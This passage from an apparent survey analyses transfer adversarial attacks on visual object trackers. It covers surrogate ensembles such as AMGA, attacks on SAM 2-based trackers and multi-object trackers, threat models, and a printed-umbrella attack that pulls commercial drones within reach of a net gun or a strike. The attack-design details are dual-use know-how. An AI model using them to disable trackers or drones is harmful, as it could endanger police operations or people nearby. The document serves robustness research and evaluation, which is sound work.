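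*SPARK* therefore provides fairly good evidence that faint noise from a few gradient steps doesn't steer a tracker with a different backbone. It doesn't show that targeted attacks fail to transfer in general, and the fake target is a partial counterexample. The effect of changing the tracker family is much less certain, because neither *SPARK* nor the fake-target study reports a targeted score across families. A convincing test would apply both attacks to Siamese, discriminative and transformer victims, with the path kept well away from the object. It would also report how often each victim meets that path on clean video and under random noise of the same strength.

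## Attacks trained on several surrogate trackers

Most transfer attacks on trackers lose much of their strength when the victim's backbone or design differs from the surrogate's. The standard remedy in attacks on image classifiers is to compute the noise on several surrogates at once. The adaptive meta-gradient adversarial attack (AMGA), from 2025, applies this remedy to trackers, but its eight surrogates are all image classifiers.

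### Overfitting to one surrogate

An attack that follows one network's gradient exploits the weaknesses that lower that network's score fastest. Some of these weaknesses are common to many networks, and others exist only in one set of trained weights. Noise that relies on weaknesses specific to the surrogate's weights is overfitted to the surrogate.

Suppose each network's gradient has strength 1 in a direction that all networks share and strength 2 in a direction of its own. The gradient then has length √5, so noise of length 1 computed on one network has a component of 1/√5 = 0.45 in the shared direction, and only that component affects other networks. If the attacker averages the gradients of k such networks, the shared part stays at 1 and each private part shrinks to 2/k. The noise's shared component becomes 1/√(1 + 4/k), which is 0.58 for two surrogates and 0.82 for eight. But the effect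 on each surrogate falls from 2.24 with one surrogate to 1.22 with eight, because the noise no longer closely matches any one surrogate's gradient.

Averaging helps less if the surrogates share peculiarities, for instance because they have the same backbone. This agrees with findings from research on classifiers, listed in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024), that transfer improves with the number and variety of surrogates. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) warns that noise can still overfit to the whole set, and that attackers may struggle to obtain several surrogates. Obtaining them is less of a problem for trackers, since many developers publish their weights.

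### One painted car and three Siamese trackers

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *STA*, tested whether fitting an attack to two trackers helps against a third. They attacked SiamFC, DaSiamRPN and SiamVGG, which is SiamFC with a deeper backbone. They changed the paint of a computer-generated car instead of adding noise to finished frames. For SiamFC and SiamVGG, they searched for a texture that makes two views of the car score as dissimilar. For DaSiamRPN, they trained the texture so that the tracker classifies the car as background. To fit one texture to several trackers, they trained it against each in turn, with smaller and smaller steps.

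In the 60-frame test video, the car crosses a bridge, where five columns briefly hide it. The table gives the mean IoU (out of 100) between the tracker's box and the car.

| Victim | Original car | Random texture | Fitted to the victim | Fitted to one other tracker | Fitted to both others | Fitted to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamFC | 82.8 | 83.4 | 17.4 | 83.8 and 86.2 | 87.7 | 10.3 |
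| SiamVGG | 87.0 | 86.3 | 59.4 | 81.7 and 87.9 | 79.8 | 76.7 |
| DaSiamRPN | 59.0 | 56.7 | 13.7 | 58.1 and 58.1 | 58.7 | 14.7 |

A texture fitted to two of the trackers hardly affects the third. SiamFC follows the textured car better than the original car, and DaSiamRPN's score barely changes. SiamVGG loses 7 points, compared with 5 for the more effective of the two textures fitted to a single surrogate.

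Wu and colleagues report that the texture fitted to all three trackers fools each of them, but it lowers SiamVGG's score by only 10 points, compared with 28 for the texture fitted to SiamVGG alone. The other two trackers seem to have dominated the joint fit. *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023) addresses this kind of imbalance in attacks on classifiers by weighting each surrogate's gradient according to its contribution to the attack.

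The textures look different, with coloured spots for SiamFC and two kinds of wave pattern for the other trackers, so the trackers may have had little weakness in common. But the test used only two surrogates and one car in one rendered scene, which is too little to show how often training on several surrogates fails.

### How AMGA computes its noise

*Towards Adaptive Meta-Gradient Adversarial Examples for Visual Tracking* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes AMGA as drawing from a large "model repository" that contains Inception-v3, ResNet-152, MobileNetV2, DenseNet-161, VGG-19, AlexNet, SqueezeNet and Wide ResNet-50. All are convolutional image classifiers, and none outputs a bounding box.

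In each round, the attack draws n + 1 of these classifiers at random. It uses the first n together, in a stage called meta-training, and combines their predicted probabilities into one prediction:

p(x) = β₁p₁(x) + … + βₙpₙ(x)

The weights β add up to 1, and the attack adjusts them as it goes. It then computes the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the combined prediction gives less probability to the correct label, and changes the noise δ to raise that loss. Momentum steadies the changes:

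m ← 0.9 · m + g/‖g‖, then δ ← δ + 0.01 · sign(m)

Here g is the gradient of the loss and m is a running total of past gradients. Suppose the first scaled gradient for one pixel value is 0.6 and the next is −0.5. The total is then 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.04, so the pixel value keeps rising although the latest gradient points down. The running total matters because each new draw of classifiers can pull the noise in a different direction. The attack also rescales and pads the frame at random during the search, so the noise doesn't depend on one exact position.

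After k such steps, the attack moves to meta-testing, where it applies the noise to the remaining classifier and takes one more step along that classifier's gradient. Both stages use gradients, and the equations don't include any check on whether the noise transferred, so the held-back classifier is in effect one more surrogate that the attack uses last. Tian and colleagues describe the first stage as a white-box attack and the second as a simulated black-box attack. Finally, a Gaussian blur removes the finest detail from the noise.

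The loss needs a correct label for each frame, but tracking videos come with boxes, not the labels these classifiers use. Tian and colleagues don't explain where the labels come from. An attacker could use the classifiers' own predictions on the clean frame, but in a street scene the predicted label might be "traffic light" when the tracker is following a pedestrian.

### Damage to seven trackers

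Tian and colleagues tested the noise on two Siamese trackers (SiamCAR and SiamRPN++), the discriminative tracker DiMP and four transformer trackers, including two not yet described, OSTrack and SeqTrack. OSTrack extracts and compares features in one network, as MixFormer does, and drops background patches during processing. SeqTrack generates the box's coordinates one at a time, much as a language model generates words.

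Each table cell gives the scores on clean video, under random Gaussian noise and under AMGA. For OTB100 (which Tian and colleagues call OTB2015) and LaSOT, the score is the paper's "success rate", which appears to be AUC. For GOT-10k, it is AO.

| Tracker | OTB100 | LaSOT | GOT-10k |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamCAR | 0.673 / 0.645 / 0.533 | 0.457 / 0.428 / 0.224 | 0.568 / 0.523 / 0.419 |
| SiamRPN++ | 0.639 / 0.626 / 0.420 | 0.495 / 0.494 / 0.283 | 0.512 / 0.481 / 0.403 |
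| DiMP | 0.664 / 0.648 / 0.363 | 0.569 / 0.513 / 0.371 | 0.606 / 0.512 / 0.424 |
| MixFormer | 0.690 / 0.639 / 0.388 | 0.702 / 0.682 / 0.443 | 0.720 / 0.682 / 0.548 |
| TransT | 0.678 / 0.648 / 0.464 | 0.642 / 0.641 / 0.458 | 0.723 / 0.623 / 0.586 |
| OSTrack | 0.676 / 0.592 / 0.374 | 0.691 / 0.678 / 0.492 | 0.708 / 0.645 / 0.491 |
| SeqTrack | 0.687 / 0.623 / 0.386 | 0.698 / 0.658 / 0.430 | 0.745 / 0.673 / 0.512 |

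AMGA does more harm than random noise in all 21 comparisons, without querying the victim trackers. The trackers lose 21% to 45% of their score on OTB100, 29% to 51% on LaSOT and 19% to 31% on GOT-10k. No tracker family is consistently robust. SiamCAR loses the smallest share of its score on OTB100 but the largest on LaSOT.

Random noise accounts for more of the damage on GOT-10k than on the other benchmarks. It causes 52% of DiMP's loss there and 73% of TransT's, so AMGA's noise lowers TransT's score by only 3.7 points more than random noise does, on a 100-point scale. The random noise is also an imperfect control, because AMGA's noise is blurred and the random noise apparently isn't.

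Tian and colleagues set no limit on the change per pixel. For the noise level on SiamRPN++, they report a structural similarity of 0.906 and a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 31.76 dB. This PSNR corresponds to a typical change of about 6.6 on the scale from 0 to 255.

### Whether the noise crosses tracker families

The surrogates are all image classifiers, so none of the seven victim trackers shares a family with them. The experiment shows that noise computed on image classifiers can harm Siamese, discriminative and transformer trackers. It doesn't test whether noise fitted to Siamese and transformer trackers would transfer to a discriminative one, which is what someone evaluating DiMP would want to know. Testing that would require a pool of surrogate trackers with one whole family left out at a time, much as Wu and colleagues left out single trackers.

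AMGA's attacks transfer from convolutional networks to trackers that extract features through attention. Results on classifiers suggest that this should be difficult. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), an ensemble attack fooled two convolutional networks on about 78% of images, but two vision transformers on only 30% and 34%. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested 3,540 surrogate-victim pairs and found more transfer between detectors that shared a backbone or training data.

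AMGA takes fewer points from SiamCAR, SiamRPN++, DiMP and TransT than from MixFormer, OSTrack and SeqTrack, even though the first four have ResNet backbones resembling two of the eight classifiers. After subtracting the effect of random noise, those four lose an average of 19.7 points on OTB100, 18.5 on LaSOT and 7.7 on GOT-10k. The other three, which rely on attention from the first layers, lose 23.5, 21.8 and 15.0 on the same benchmarks. They start from higher scores, and on LaSOT the order reverses when losses are measured as a share of the clean score. Still, the results give no sign that attention protects a tracker from noise made on convolutional networks.

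Computing noise on a pool of classifiers instead of a single Siamese tracker may help against victims that aren't Siamese. The transferred RTAA attack, computed on SiamRPN++ alone, lowered AUC on OTB100 by 35 points more than random noise did for SiamCAR, 14 for DiMP and 8 for TransT. AMGA, which used eight classifiers, lowered it by 11, 29 and 18 points more than random noise, respectively. AMGA was therefore about twice as effective against DiMP and TransT, but much less effective against SiamCAR, which is Siamese like RTAA's surrogate. Random noise did similar harm in both studies, so the two attacks probably used similar amounts of noise.

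*Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) attacked multi-object trackers using one surrogate at a time. Noise generated on MOTRv2 lowered the score of its predecessor, MOTR, from 58.6 to about 42.8, as much as noise generated on MOTR itself did. Noise from either tracker lowered the scores of MeMOTR and Samba, which have their own memory modules, by only about 7 points. An attacker who knows the victim's tracker family may therefore gain more from one closely related surrogate than from many unrelated ones.

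This also affects how developers should test trackers. According to the deepfake study, a low success rate from one surrogate, or an average over many unrelated ones, can hide a weakness that another surrogate would reveal. By that reasoning, SiamCAR's loss of 21% under AMGA on OTB100 is weak evidence of how robust it is, because it lost much more to noise from SiamRPN++.

### How much the extra surrogates contribute

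Tian and colleagues never ran AMGA with a single classifier, so the gain from using eight is unknown. They did test removing other parts of the attack, using SiamRPN++ on OTB100. The full attack lowers AUC by 21.9 points, compared with 14.4 without momentum, 15.4 without the blur, and 13.2 with the meta-gradient procedure alone. The comparison doesn't include a plain average over the same classifiers, which would show whether the two-stage procedure adds anything.

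The blur test also mixes two effects. The table shows the results as the blur gets wider, with the typical change per pixel value calculated from the reported PSNR.

| Width of blur (pixels) | Drop in AUC | SSIM | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25.9 points | 0.851 | 12.4 |
| 1 | 21.9 points | 0.906 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 16.6 points | 0.883 | 10.4 |

Tian and colleagues write that a wider blur makes the noise harder to see, but in their own results the noise is more visible at width 2 than at width 1. Blurring a given pattern more widely should make it fainter, so the noise at width 2 was probably stronger before blurring. The narrowest blur does the most damage but leaves almost twice as much noise as the setting they chose.

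The AMGA paper also claims to beat earlier black-box attacks on SiamRPN++, including the IoU attack, with a drop of 21.9 points against the IoU attack's 19.6. The 19.6 figure exactly matches the one in the IoU attack paper, but the clean tracker scored 0.695 there and 0.639 in the AMGA paper, so the comparison is between separate experiments with different starting scores and noise. AMGA seems to do roughly as much damage to this tracker as the IoU attack does, without querying it.

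That reduces the number of queries, but the attack is still slow. AMGA processes 1.1 frames per second on a fast graphics card, which is 27 times too slow for live video. The delay would occur only once if the attack altered only the first frame, and one passage does describe adding noise to the "initial frame". But Tian and colleagues also discuss keeping the noise consistent from frame to frame. The LaSOT results suggest that the attack alters every frame, since SiamRPN++ loses 43% there, compared with 9% under DIMBA's first-frame attack.

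The attack otherwise requires little access. The equations use neither the victim's boxes nor its search region, so an attacker who can alter whole frames may not need to know which object the tracker is following. But a later passage mentions noise aimed at "regions of interest". If the attack restricts its noise to such regions, the attacker must at least know where the object is.

### Features tied to the object

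An attacker can also reduce overfitting by aiming the noise at features that belong to the object rather than to the source model, as Yao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) do in *Transferable Black Box Attack on Visual Object Tracking Based on Important Features*. The reasoning is that two trackers following a red car both need features that respond to its colour and outline, whereas one network's reaction to faint background texture may have no counterpart in the other. Noise that suppresses the object's features should therefore transfer better.

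AMGA looks for a common weakness by averaging across classifiers to cancel what is peculiar to each. A feature-based attack is designed to pick out the useful features inside the surrogate, so it could work with only one surrogate. An attacker could also combine the two approaches by disturbing object features in several trackers at once.

Two attacks from 2026 are also selective about what they disturb, but neither paper's abstract mentions a black-box or transfer test. *Saliency-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Visual Trackers* (2026) uses text descriptions to find regions that resemble the object, then weakens the tracker's ability to tell the object from its background. The abstract reports success on "multiple types of trackers", but that alone isn't evidence of transfer, because an attacker with full access can compute new noise for each tracker.

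*Attack Intensity is Target-Related* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) alters only a few key pixels in the first frame and finds that the amount of noise needed depends strongly on the object, including its visual complexity and the number of distinct regions in it. If the same holds for transferred noise, a fixed noise limit makes some videos much harder to attack than others. Part of the difference between AMGA's results on OTB100, LaSOT and GOT-10k may then come from the objects in them.

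## Transfer among trackers built on the same base model

AMGA's seven victims were separately trained trackers. Most of the leading trackers in 2026 are more closely related, because they are built on Meta's SAM models. SAM 2 would therefore be a good surrogate for attacking an unknown modern tracker.

### What the SAM 2 trackers share

Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues (2024) released the weights and training code of *SAM 2* under permissive licences, so anyone can build a tracker on it or compute gradients through it. Its image encoder turns each frame into features without any information about which object the user marked. Memory attention then combines these features with the stored frames, and a mask decoder produces candidate masks and predicts whether the object is in the frame.

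Developers of SAM 2 trackers have mostly changed what the model stores in memory. *SAMURAI* (2024) adds a motion check, and DAM4SAM stores distractor frames separately. *A Distractor-Aware Memory for Visual Object Tracking with SAM2* (2024) reports that DAM4SAM's memory needs no retraining and slows the tracker only from 13.3 to 11 frames per second. SAMITE adds prompts about the object's position, and SAM2Long gives more weight to memories with high confidence scores for the object's presence.

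Gebremedhin and colleagues tested transfer among these four trackers and plain SAM 2.1, an updated release of SAM 2. All five used the weights of the large version, SAM 2.1-L, so they share an encoder and differ mainly in how they manage memory and choose between masks.

### One altered frame or one pattern for the whole video

DistractAttack requires white-box access to the surrogate. It runs the tracker on the clean and altered videos in parallel and looks for distractors, which are regions that the tracker might confuse with the object. These include regions that resemble the object, regions covered by the decoder's rejected masks, and places where its attention drifts under attack. The attack then changes the pixels so that the tracker stops masking the object, masks the most promising distractors, and computes features for the object that resemble theirs.

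In the attack's one-shot setting (OP), the attacker alters only the first frame, changing each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. In the video setting (VP), the attacker computes one pattern for each video and adds it to every frame, changing each pixel value by at most 8. Both settings use ten gradient steps.

The score is tracking quality, Q, which is the average overlap between the predicted and true boxes. If the object is out of view and the tracker reports nothing, the frame counts as 1. If only one of the two boxes exists, the frame counts as 0. A video with overlaps of 0.8 and 0.6, one lost frame and one correctly reported absence has a Q of (0.8 + 0.6 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.6. The test set contains 100-frame stretches of 104 videos from four benchmarks.

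On clean video, SAM 2.1-L has a Q of 0.836. When the attacks use the tracker's own gradients, VP lowers Q to 0.420 and OP lowers it to 0.076. OP does much more damage even though it changes only one frame and has half of VP's noise limit. Under OP, the tracker reports no object in 66% of the frames where the object is visible, and in another 9% its box misses the object completely. Under VP, these shares are 16% and 11%.

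The first frame matters so much because SAM 2 keeps it in memory for the whole video. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Vanish into Thin Air* that noise in a single frame from the middle of a video did little harm. This fits the explanation, since SAM 2 soon replaces such a frame in its memory. OP may also benefit because the noisy first frame doesn't match the clean frames that follow. Under VP, the stored frames and the current one contain the same pattern, so their features may still match fairly well.

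Zhou and colleagues also concluded that attacking the first frame has only a limited effect on SAM 2, but they based this on DarkSAM, an attack designed for the original SAM, which segments still images. Gebremedhin and colleagues likewise found that DarkSAM has little effect when applied to the first frame, lowering Q only to 0.803. The much lower score under DistractAttack shows that the weak result came from the attack, not from any resistance of SAM 2 to changes in its first frame.

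### Transfer between the SAM 2 variants

For the transfer test, Gebremedhin and colleagues computed noise on each of the five trackers and applied it unchanged to the other four, which gives 20 pairs. The table compares the range of scores across these pairs with the white-box score on SAM 2.1-L.

| Setting | SAM 2.1-L, clean | SAM 2.1-L, own noise | Noise from another variant |
|---|---|---|---|
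| OP (first frame) | 0.836 | 0.076 | 0.076 to 0.192 |
| VP (every frame) | 0.836 | 0.420 | 0.447 to 0.642 |

Relative to SAM 2.1-L's clean score, transferred OP noise lowers Q by 77% to 91%, and transferred VP noise lowers it by 23% to 47%. These percentages are approximate because the paper's tables give a clean Q only for SAM 2.1-L, and the variants probably start somewhat higher. The tables also have no row for random noise, but the weakest attack in the comparison, AttackSAM, lowers Q only to 0.798 under VP and 0.816 under OP with the same noise limits. Random noise would probably do no more harm than that, so it can't explain most of the damage.

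OP transfers almost without loss, largely because the trackers share weights. All five run the first frame through the same encoder and store much the same damaged memory. Their memory rules differ, but at the first frame there are no earlier frames to select from and no motion to check, so the rules apply only after the damaged frame is in the memory bank.

VP gives those rules more chances to reject a doubtful memory, one at every new frame, which may be why its results vary more between pairs. The rules also offer some protection in white-box tests. SAM2Long and DAM4SAM resist VP slightly better than the other variants, and SAMURAI resists it least. DAM4SAM resists OP best, though its score still falls sharply.

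A defence test also suggests, though not conclusively, that the encoder is the main weakness. Under VP, weighting the memories by confidence, as SAM2Long does, raises the Q of SAM 2.1-L from 0.420 to 0.476. Retraining part of the encoder on adversarial videos raises it to 0.515, and doing both raises it to 0.532. Gebremedhin and colleagues recomputed the attack for each defended model, so these are white-box results. They didn't test whether noise computed on the original encoder still works on the retrained one. That test would show how much transfer depends on identical weights.

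The 20 pairs therefore measure transfer only between trackers built on the same base model. *SPARK* ran a similar test when it added online updates to a Siamese tracker and found that noise made on the version without updates worked about as well against the updated version. In both cases, the attacker has the victim's feature network but lacks its update rules. This is a realistic position for someone attacking a product built on public weights, but the result can't be used to predict transfer to DiMP or MixFormer.

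### Other model sizes and later frames

SAM 2.1 comes in four sizes (tiny, small, base-plus and large), each with its own trained weights, so transfer between sizes is a harder test than transfer between variants of the large model. Gebremedhin and colleagues report that the noise remains effective across sizes. The sizes are about equally vulnerable, with Q under VP between 0.387 and 0.420. But all four are still closely related, because Meta used the same general design and training method for each.

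A comparison with the original SAM suggests that a similar design is not enough for an attack to transfer. SAM 2 has a mask decoder much like SAM's but a different image encoder. Zhou and colleagues report that DarkSAM lowers SAM's segmentation score by 98% but SAM 2's by only 22%, averaged over two video datasets. These figures may not measure transferred noise, because "transfer" here could also mean rerunning the attack method on SAM 2, in which case the gap would show that the method suits SAM 2 poorly.

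Zhou and colleagues designed UAP-SAM2, which computes one pattern for all videos, frames and prompts. The pattern makes the object look like background and moves the encoder's features away from those of the clean frame. It also makes the features of consecutive attacked frames differ as much as possible, to stop the stored frames from matching the current one. DistractAttack instead collects evidence about distractors over many frames.

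When both attacks use the same noise limits and fit their noise to each video, UAP-SAM2 lowers Q to 0.689 under VP and 0.245 under OP, while DistractAttack lowers it to 0.420 and 0.076. This setup changes UAP-SAM2 considerably, since it is designed to avoid fitting noise to each video. The results therefore show that DistractAttack has the more harmful objective on SAM 2.1-L, but not that a universal pattern from UAP-SAM2 would transfer less well to other trackers.

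Gebremedhin and colleagues also tested whether noise still works on frames that the attacker didn't use to compute it. For ten videos, they fitted the noise to the first 100 frames, then ran the tracker up to frames 400, 700 and 1,000. Q rose by 28.7% under DistractAttack and 46.1% under UAP-SAM2, so both attacks became less effective, but DistractAttack weakened less.

These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting scores. A 46.1% rise from UAP-SAM2's average of 0.689 in the main test would give 1.007, above the maximum of 1, so its starting score on these ten videos must have been lower. The same gain is also a larger percentage of a low starting score. A rise from 0.2 to 0.3 is 50%, while a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 is only 17%. The surrogate and the victim were both SAM 2.1-L, so the test covers unseen frames but not an unknown tracker. The result still matters for access, because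 an attacker whose noise keeps working after frame 100 doesn't need the whole video in advance.

### Multi-object trackers with separately trained weights

The five trackers in *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, by contrast, share design ideas but not a full set of weights. They follow all the pedestrians in a scene and represent each one by a track query, a list of numbers that the tracker passes from frame to frame. (These queries are unrelated to an attacker's queries.) MOTR introduced the scheme, MOTRv2 added an external detector, and CO-MOT changed the training. MeMOTR and Samba have modules for long-term memory.

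The paper's attack, FADE, has two versions. One floods the tracker's limited set of track queries with false objects, so the tracker drops real ones. The other corrupts the stored queries, so the tracker no longer recognises a pedestrian from one frame to the next. For the transfer test, the attacker altered three frames. The table shows how many HOTA points each victim lost under the flooding version. HOTA is a score out of 100 that combines how well a tracker detects objects and how well it keeps their identities apart.

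| Surrogate | MOTR | MOTRv2 | MeMOTR | Samba | CO-MOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 15.9 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| MOTRv2 | 15.8 | 32.0 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 13.4 |
| MeMOTR | 12.4 | 6.2 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 5.7 |
| Samba | 10.9 | 6.1 | 10.9 | 26.6 | 6.0 |
| CO-MOT | 15.9 | 10.3 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 31.1 |

*Out of Sight, Out of Track* groups the trackers into three clusters with strong transfer. MOTR and MOTRv2 update their queries in similar ways, MOTRv2 and CO-MOT rely on similar detectors, and MeMOTR and Samba both have memory modules.

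The results support the last two clusters, but the effect is modest. Noise from Samba lowers MeMOTR's score by 10.9 points, while noise from any of the other three surrogates lowers it by about 7. Across both clusters, noise from the related surrogate lowers the victim's score by roughly 4 to 7 points more than noise from the average unrelated one. The test has no random-noise control, so part of the 6- or 7-point drop caused by unrelated surrogates may reflect a general sensitivity to noise.

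The evidence for the first cluster is weaker. MOTR loses as much to noise from CO-MOT as to noise from MOTRv2 or from itself, so its losses are weak evidence about shared update logic. MOTRv2 loses 7.9 points to noise from MOTR, which is less than it loses to noise from CO-MOT and far less than the 32.0 it loses to its own noise.

The detector cluster also depends on the attack. When the attacker corrupts memory instead of flooding the tracker, MOTRv2 loses 8.1 points to noise from either CO-MOT or MOTR. The memory cluster still appears under this attack, with MeMOTR losing 12.2 points to noise from Samba and about 7 to noise from the others.

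Apart from MOTR, even attacks transferred between related trackers cause only about 30% to 45% of the damage that flooding causes with the victim's own gradients. On the SAM 2 trackers, transferred VP noise caused 47% to 94% of the damage of the white-box attack on SAM 2.1-L. The tasks and scores differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is consistent with shared weights helping transfer more than a shared design does.

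### Which shared properties matter among 60 deepfake detectors

Neither tracker study can separate the effects of backbone, weights and training data, because too few trackers differ in only one of them. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* avoids this problem by training 60 detectors, one for each combination of six backbones, two kinds of pre-training (on general images or for face recognition) and five sets of manipulated training images. The detectors are image classifiers that label a face as real or manipulated, so they have no memory and produce no boxes. Pairing each detector with every other gives 3,540 surrogate-victim pairs for each attack.

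The study compares pairs that share one property with pairs that don't, while holding the other properties fixed. It uses two attacks, each of which can change a pixel value by at most 8. AutoAttack combines several standard attacks, and CW-EOT searches for noise that still works when the image is slightly rotated, shifted, resized or made noisier. The success rate is the share of correctly detected fakes that the victim classifies as real after the attack. The table shows how many percentage points each shared property adds to this rate.

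| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same kind of pre-training | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Same broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All the effects are statistically significant, but their order of importance depends on the attack. The backbone matters most under AutoAttack, while pre-training and training data matter most under CW-EOT. A claim that noise transfers from a given surrogate to a given victim is therefore incomplete without specifying the attack.

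The broad family makes little further difference in either case. This agrees with the transferred RTAA results, where changing the backbone sometimes hindered transfer more than changing the tracker family. Pre-training may also affect transfer between trackers, since many start from the same public image networks. But the study trained each detector only once, so it doesn't measure how much transfer varies between copies trained from different random starts.

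### What a single surrogate can hide

In the deepfake study, the success rate averaged over all surrogates is only 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT, although both succeed on more than 99% of images when the surrogate is also the victim. These low averages don't show that the detectors are safe from transfer, so the study also counts the images that fool the victim with noise from at least one surrogate.

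If three surrogates each fool the victim on a different third of the images, the average success rate is 33%, but every image has some noise that works. In the study, the share of images with some noise that works is 96.4% when the attacker can use any other detector and either attack. It is still 64.5% without surrogates that have the victim's backbone or were trained on all of its manipulated images. These rates are upper bounds for a single attempt, because the attacker would need feedback from the victim to know which noise to use on each image.

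Most transfer tests on trackers use one surrogate, which can make a tracker look more or less robust than it is. ROMTrack lost only 1.8% of its average overlap on GOT-10k to CSA noise made on SiamRPN++, which has a different backbone and belongs to a different tracker family. This result shows that noise from this surrogate and attack transfers poorly to ROMTrack. A claim of robustness would also require testing noise from a tracker with ROMTrack's backbone and pre-training, preferably with more than one attack.

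DistractAttack carries the opposite risk because its surrogates match the victims so closely that a reader could mistake a weakness of SAM 2.1-L for a weakness of memory-based trackers in general. A stricter test could include existing trackers with different weights. *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* reports that adding DAM4SAM's memory module improved EfficientTAM, a real-time tracker, by 11% and EdgeTAM, a tracker for small devices, by 4%. An evaluator could apply noise computed on DAM4SAM to these two modified trackers, which share its memory rules, and to SAMURAI, which shares its weights but uses different memory rules. If the noise harmed only SAMURAI, the weakness would lie in the weights.

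Such a test is useful in practice because developers have good reason not to use SAM 2's original network. *Lean-SAM2* (2026) identifies the image encoder and memory attention as the main obstacles to running SAM 2 efficiently. Replacing the encoder to gain speed may also make noise computed on the public model less effective, but none of these experiments measures by how much.

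## Attacks on commercial drones and the access a real attacker has

In nearly all the experiments so far, the attacker edits video on the same computer that runs the tracker. Someone trying to mislead a tracker inside a drone or a security camera rarely has that much control. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) instead tested patterns printed on umbrellas against three commercial drones that follow people.

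### What each attack has to control

To alter every frame digitally, an attacker must have access to the video between the camera and the tracker, for example by controlling the video link or the stored files. Altering only the first frame takes less work, but the attacker has to act before the user starts the tracker. On a live feed, the attacker may not know which frame the tracker will start from.

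To run a query attack, an attacker must be able to read the tracker's box, which a drone may show only on its operator's controller. The attacker must also be able to reset the tracker or replay the video, which a live camera rules out.

Someone who owns a copy of the product can test patterns on it in private and perhaps extract its software, but this gives no control over the victim's video. An attacker without digital access can still put an object in front of the camera. Earlier physical attacks on trackers used TV screens, printed sheets and projectors. Xie and colleagues consider these impractical against drones, because a sheet of paper is barely visible from the air and a projector needs the right light and a flat surface nearby.

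The table shows what the main attacks require.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker reads from the victim | Reset or replay | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU attack | Every frame after the first | The box, at every query | Yes | – |
| DIMBA | First frame | All later boxes, at every query | Yes | The rest of the video and correct boxes for it |
| Low-frequency noise | Every frame | The output, probably the box | Probably | – |
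| SPARK, transferred | Search region in every frame | The last box, to place the noise | No | A surrogate tracker |
| AMGA | Probably every frame | Probably nothing | No | Image classifiers as surrogates |
| DistractAttack, one-shot | First frame | Nothing | No | Later frames and a tracker with the same base model |
| Painted car (simulated) | An object in the scene | Nothing | No | Surrogate trackers |
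| Umbrella on commercial drones | An object in the scene | Nothing during the attack | No | A surrogate tracker and, to find a pattern that works, a copy of the drone |

These requirements can't be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong. For example, a person holding an umbrella in a field has no access to the drone's video, but may have spent weeks testing patterns at home on the same drone model.

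### Comparing attacks within one threat model

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by threat model, based on whether the attacker can query the victim model, how detailed its outputs are, and how much data the attacker has that resembles its training data. They argue that researchers should compare attacks only under the same threat model, and they show how a published ranking can otherwise be wrong.

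The ranking placed ODS-RGF, an attack that uses four surrogate models to choose its queries, ahead of the Square Attack, which uses none. ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries per image on average, and the Square Attack needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues then added the same four surrogates to the Square Attack. They first tried noise computed on the surrogates and ran the Square Attack only on the images where this noise failed. This reduced the average to 117 queries, so ODS-RGF had ranked higher only because the Square Attack had been run without surrogates.

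Some comparisons between tracker attacks have the same weakness. The AMGA paper claims to beat the IoU attack, but AMGA uses eight surrogate classifiers and no queries, while the IoU attack uses queries and no surrogates. A fairer test would allow surrogates and queries for both attacks. The IoU attack might need far fewer queries if it started from noise computed on a surrogate tracker, but Jia and colleagues didn't test this. The saving could be smaller than for the Square Attack, which uses the classifier's confidence in every label.

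Suya and colleagues also found that transfer often keeps improving after the noise already fools every surrogate. When they ran one attack that aimed for a chosen label for longer, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. They therefore recommend giving attacks equal computing time instead of an equal number of steps. For trackers, the fair amount of time depends on the attacker's access. Noise for live video has to be ready before the next frame arrives, but someone designing a printed pattern can run the computation for weeks.

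Their scheme, like others built for classifiers, does not cover a tracker's bounding box or memory. A tracker's threat model also has to specify whether the attacker can alter the whole frame, only the first frame, or only an object in the scene.

### An umbrella that shrinks the tracker's box

A drone that follows a person usually estimates distance from the size of the tracker's box. If the box shrinks, the control program responds as if the person were moving away and flies the drone closer until the box is back to its original size. Suppose the box is 100 pixels tall when the drone is 12 m away. If an umbrella makes the tracker follow a region half as tall as the person, the drone moves forward until that region is 100 pixels tall, which happens at 6 m.

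Xie and colleagues call this a distance-pulling attack. They aimed for three distances: 9 m, where a net gun can catch the drone; 6 m, the range of a known attack that projects light at a drone's cameras; and 0.5 m, where the person can hit it. They note that the attacker could be a criminal bringing down a police drone or someone defending themselves against a stalker's drone.

This is a targeted attack on the size of the box. The tracker has to stay locked on the umbrella with high confidence, because if it lost the person, the drone would stop following until its operator selected the person again.

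The pattern is in plain view, so limits on pixel changes don't apply. To test whether the attack umbrella looked suspicious, Xie and colleagues showed it to 200 people with eight ordinary umbrellas, and only 10 chose it as the most suspicious.

### Results with full access to the tracker

Xie and colleagues used gradients to fit patterns to MixFormer and to SiamRPN with three backbones. They made two kinds of pattern, a basic one and a progressive one designed to keep working as the drone gets closer.

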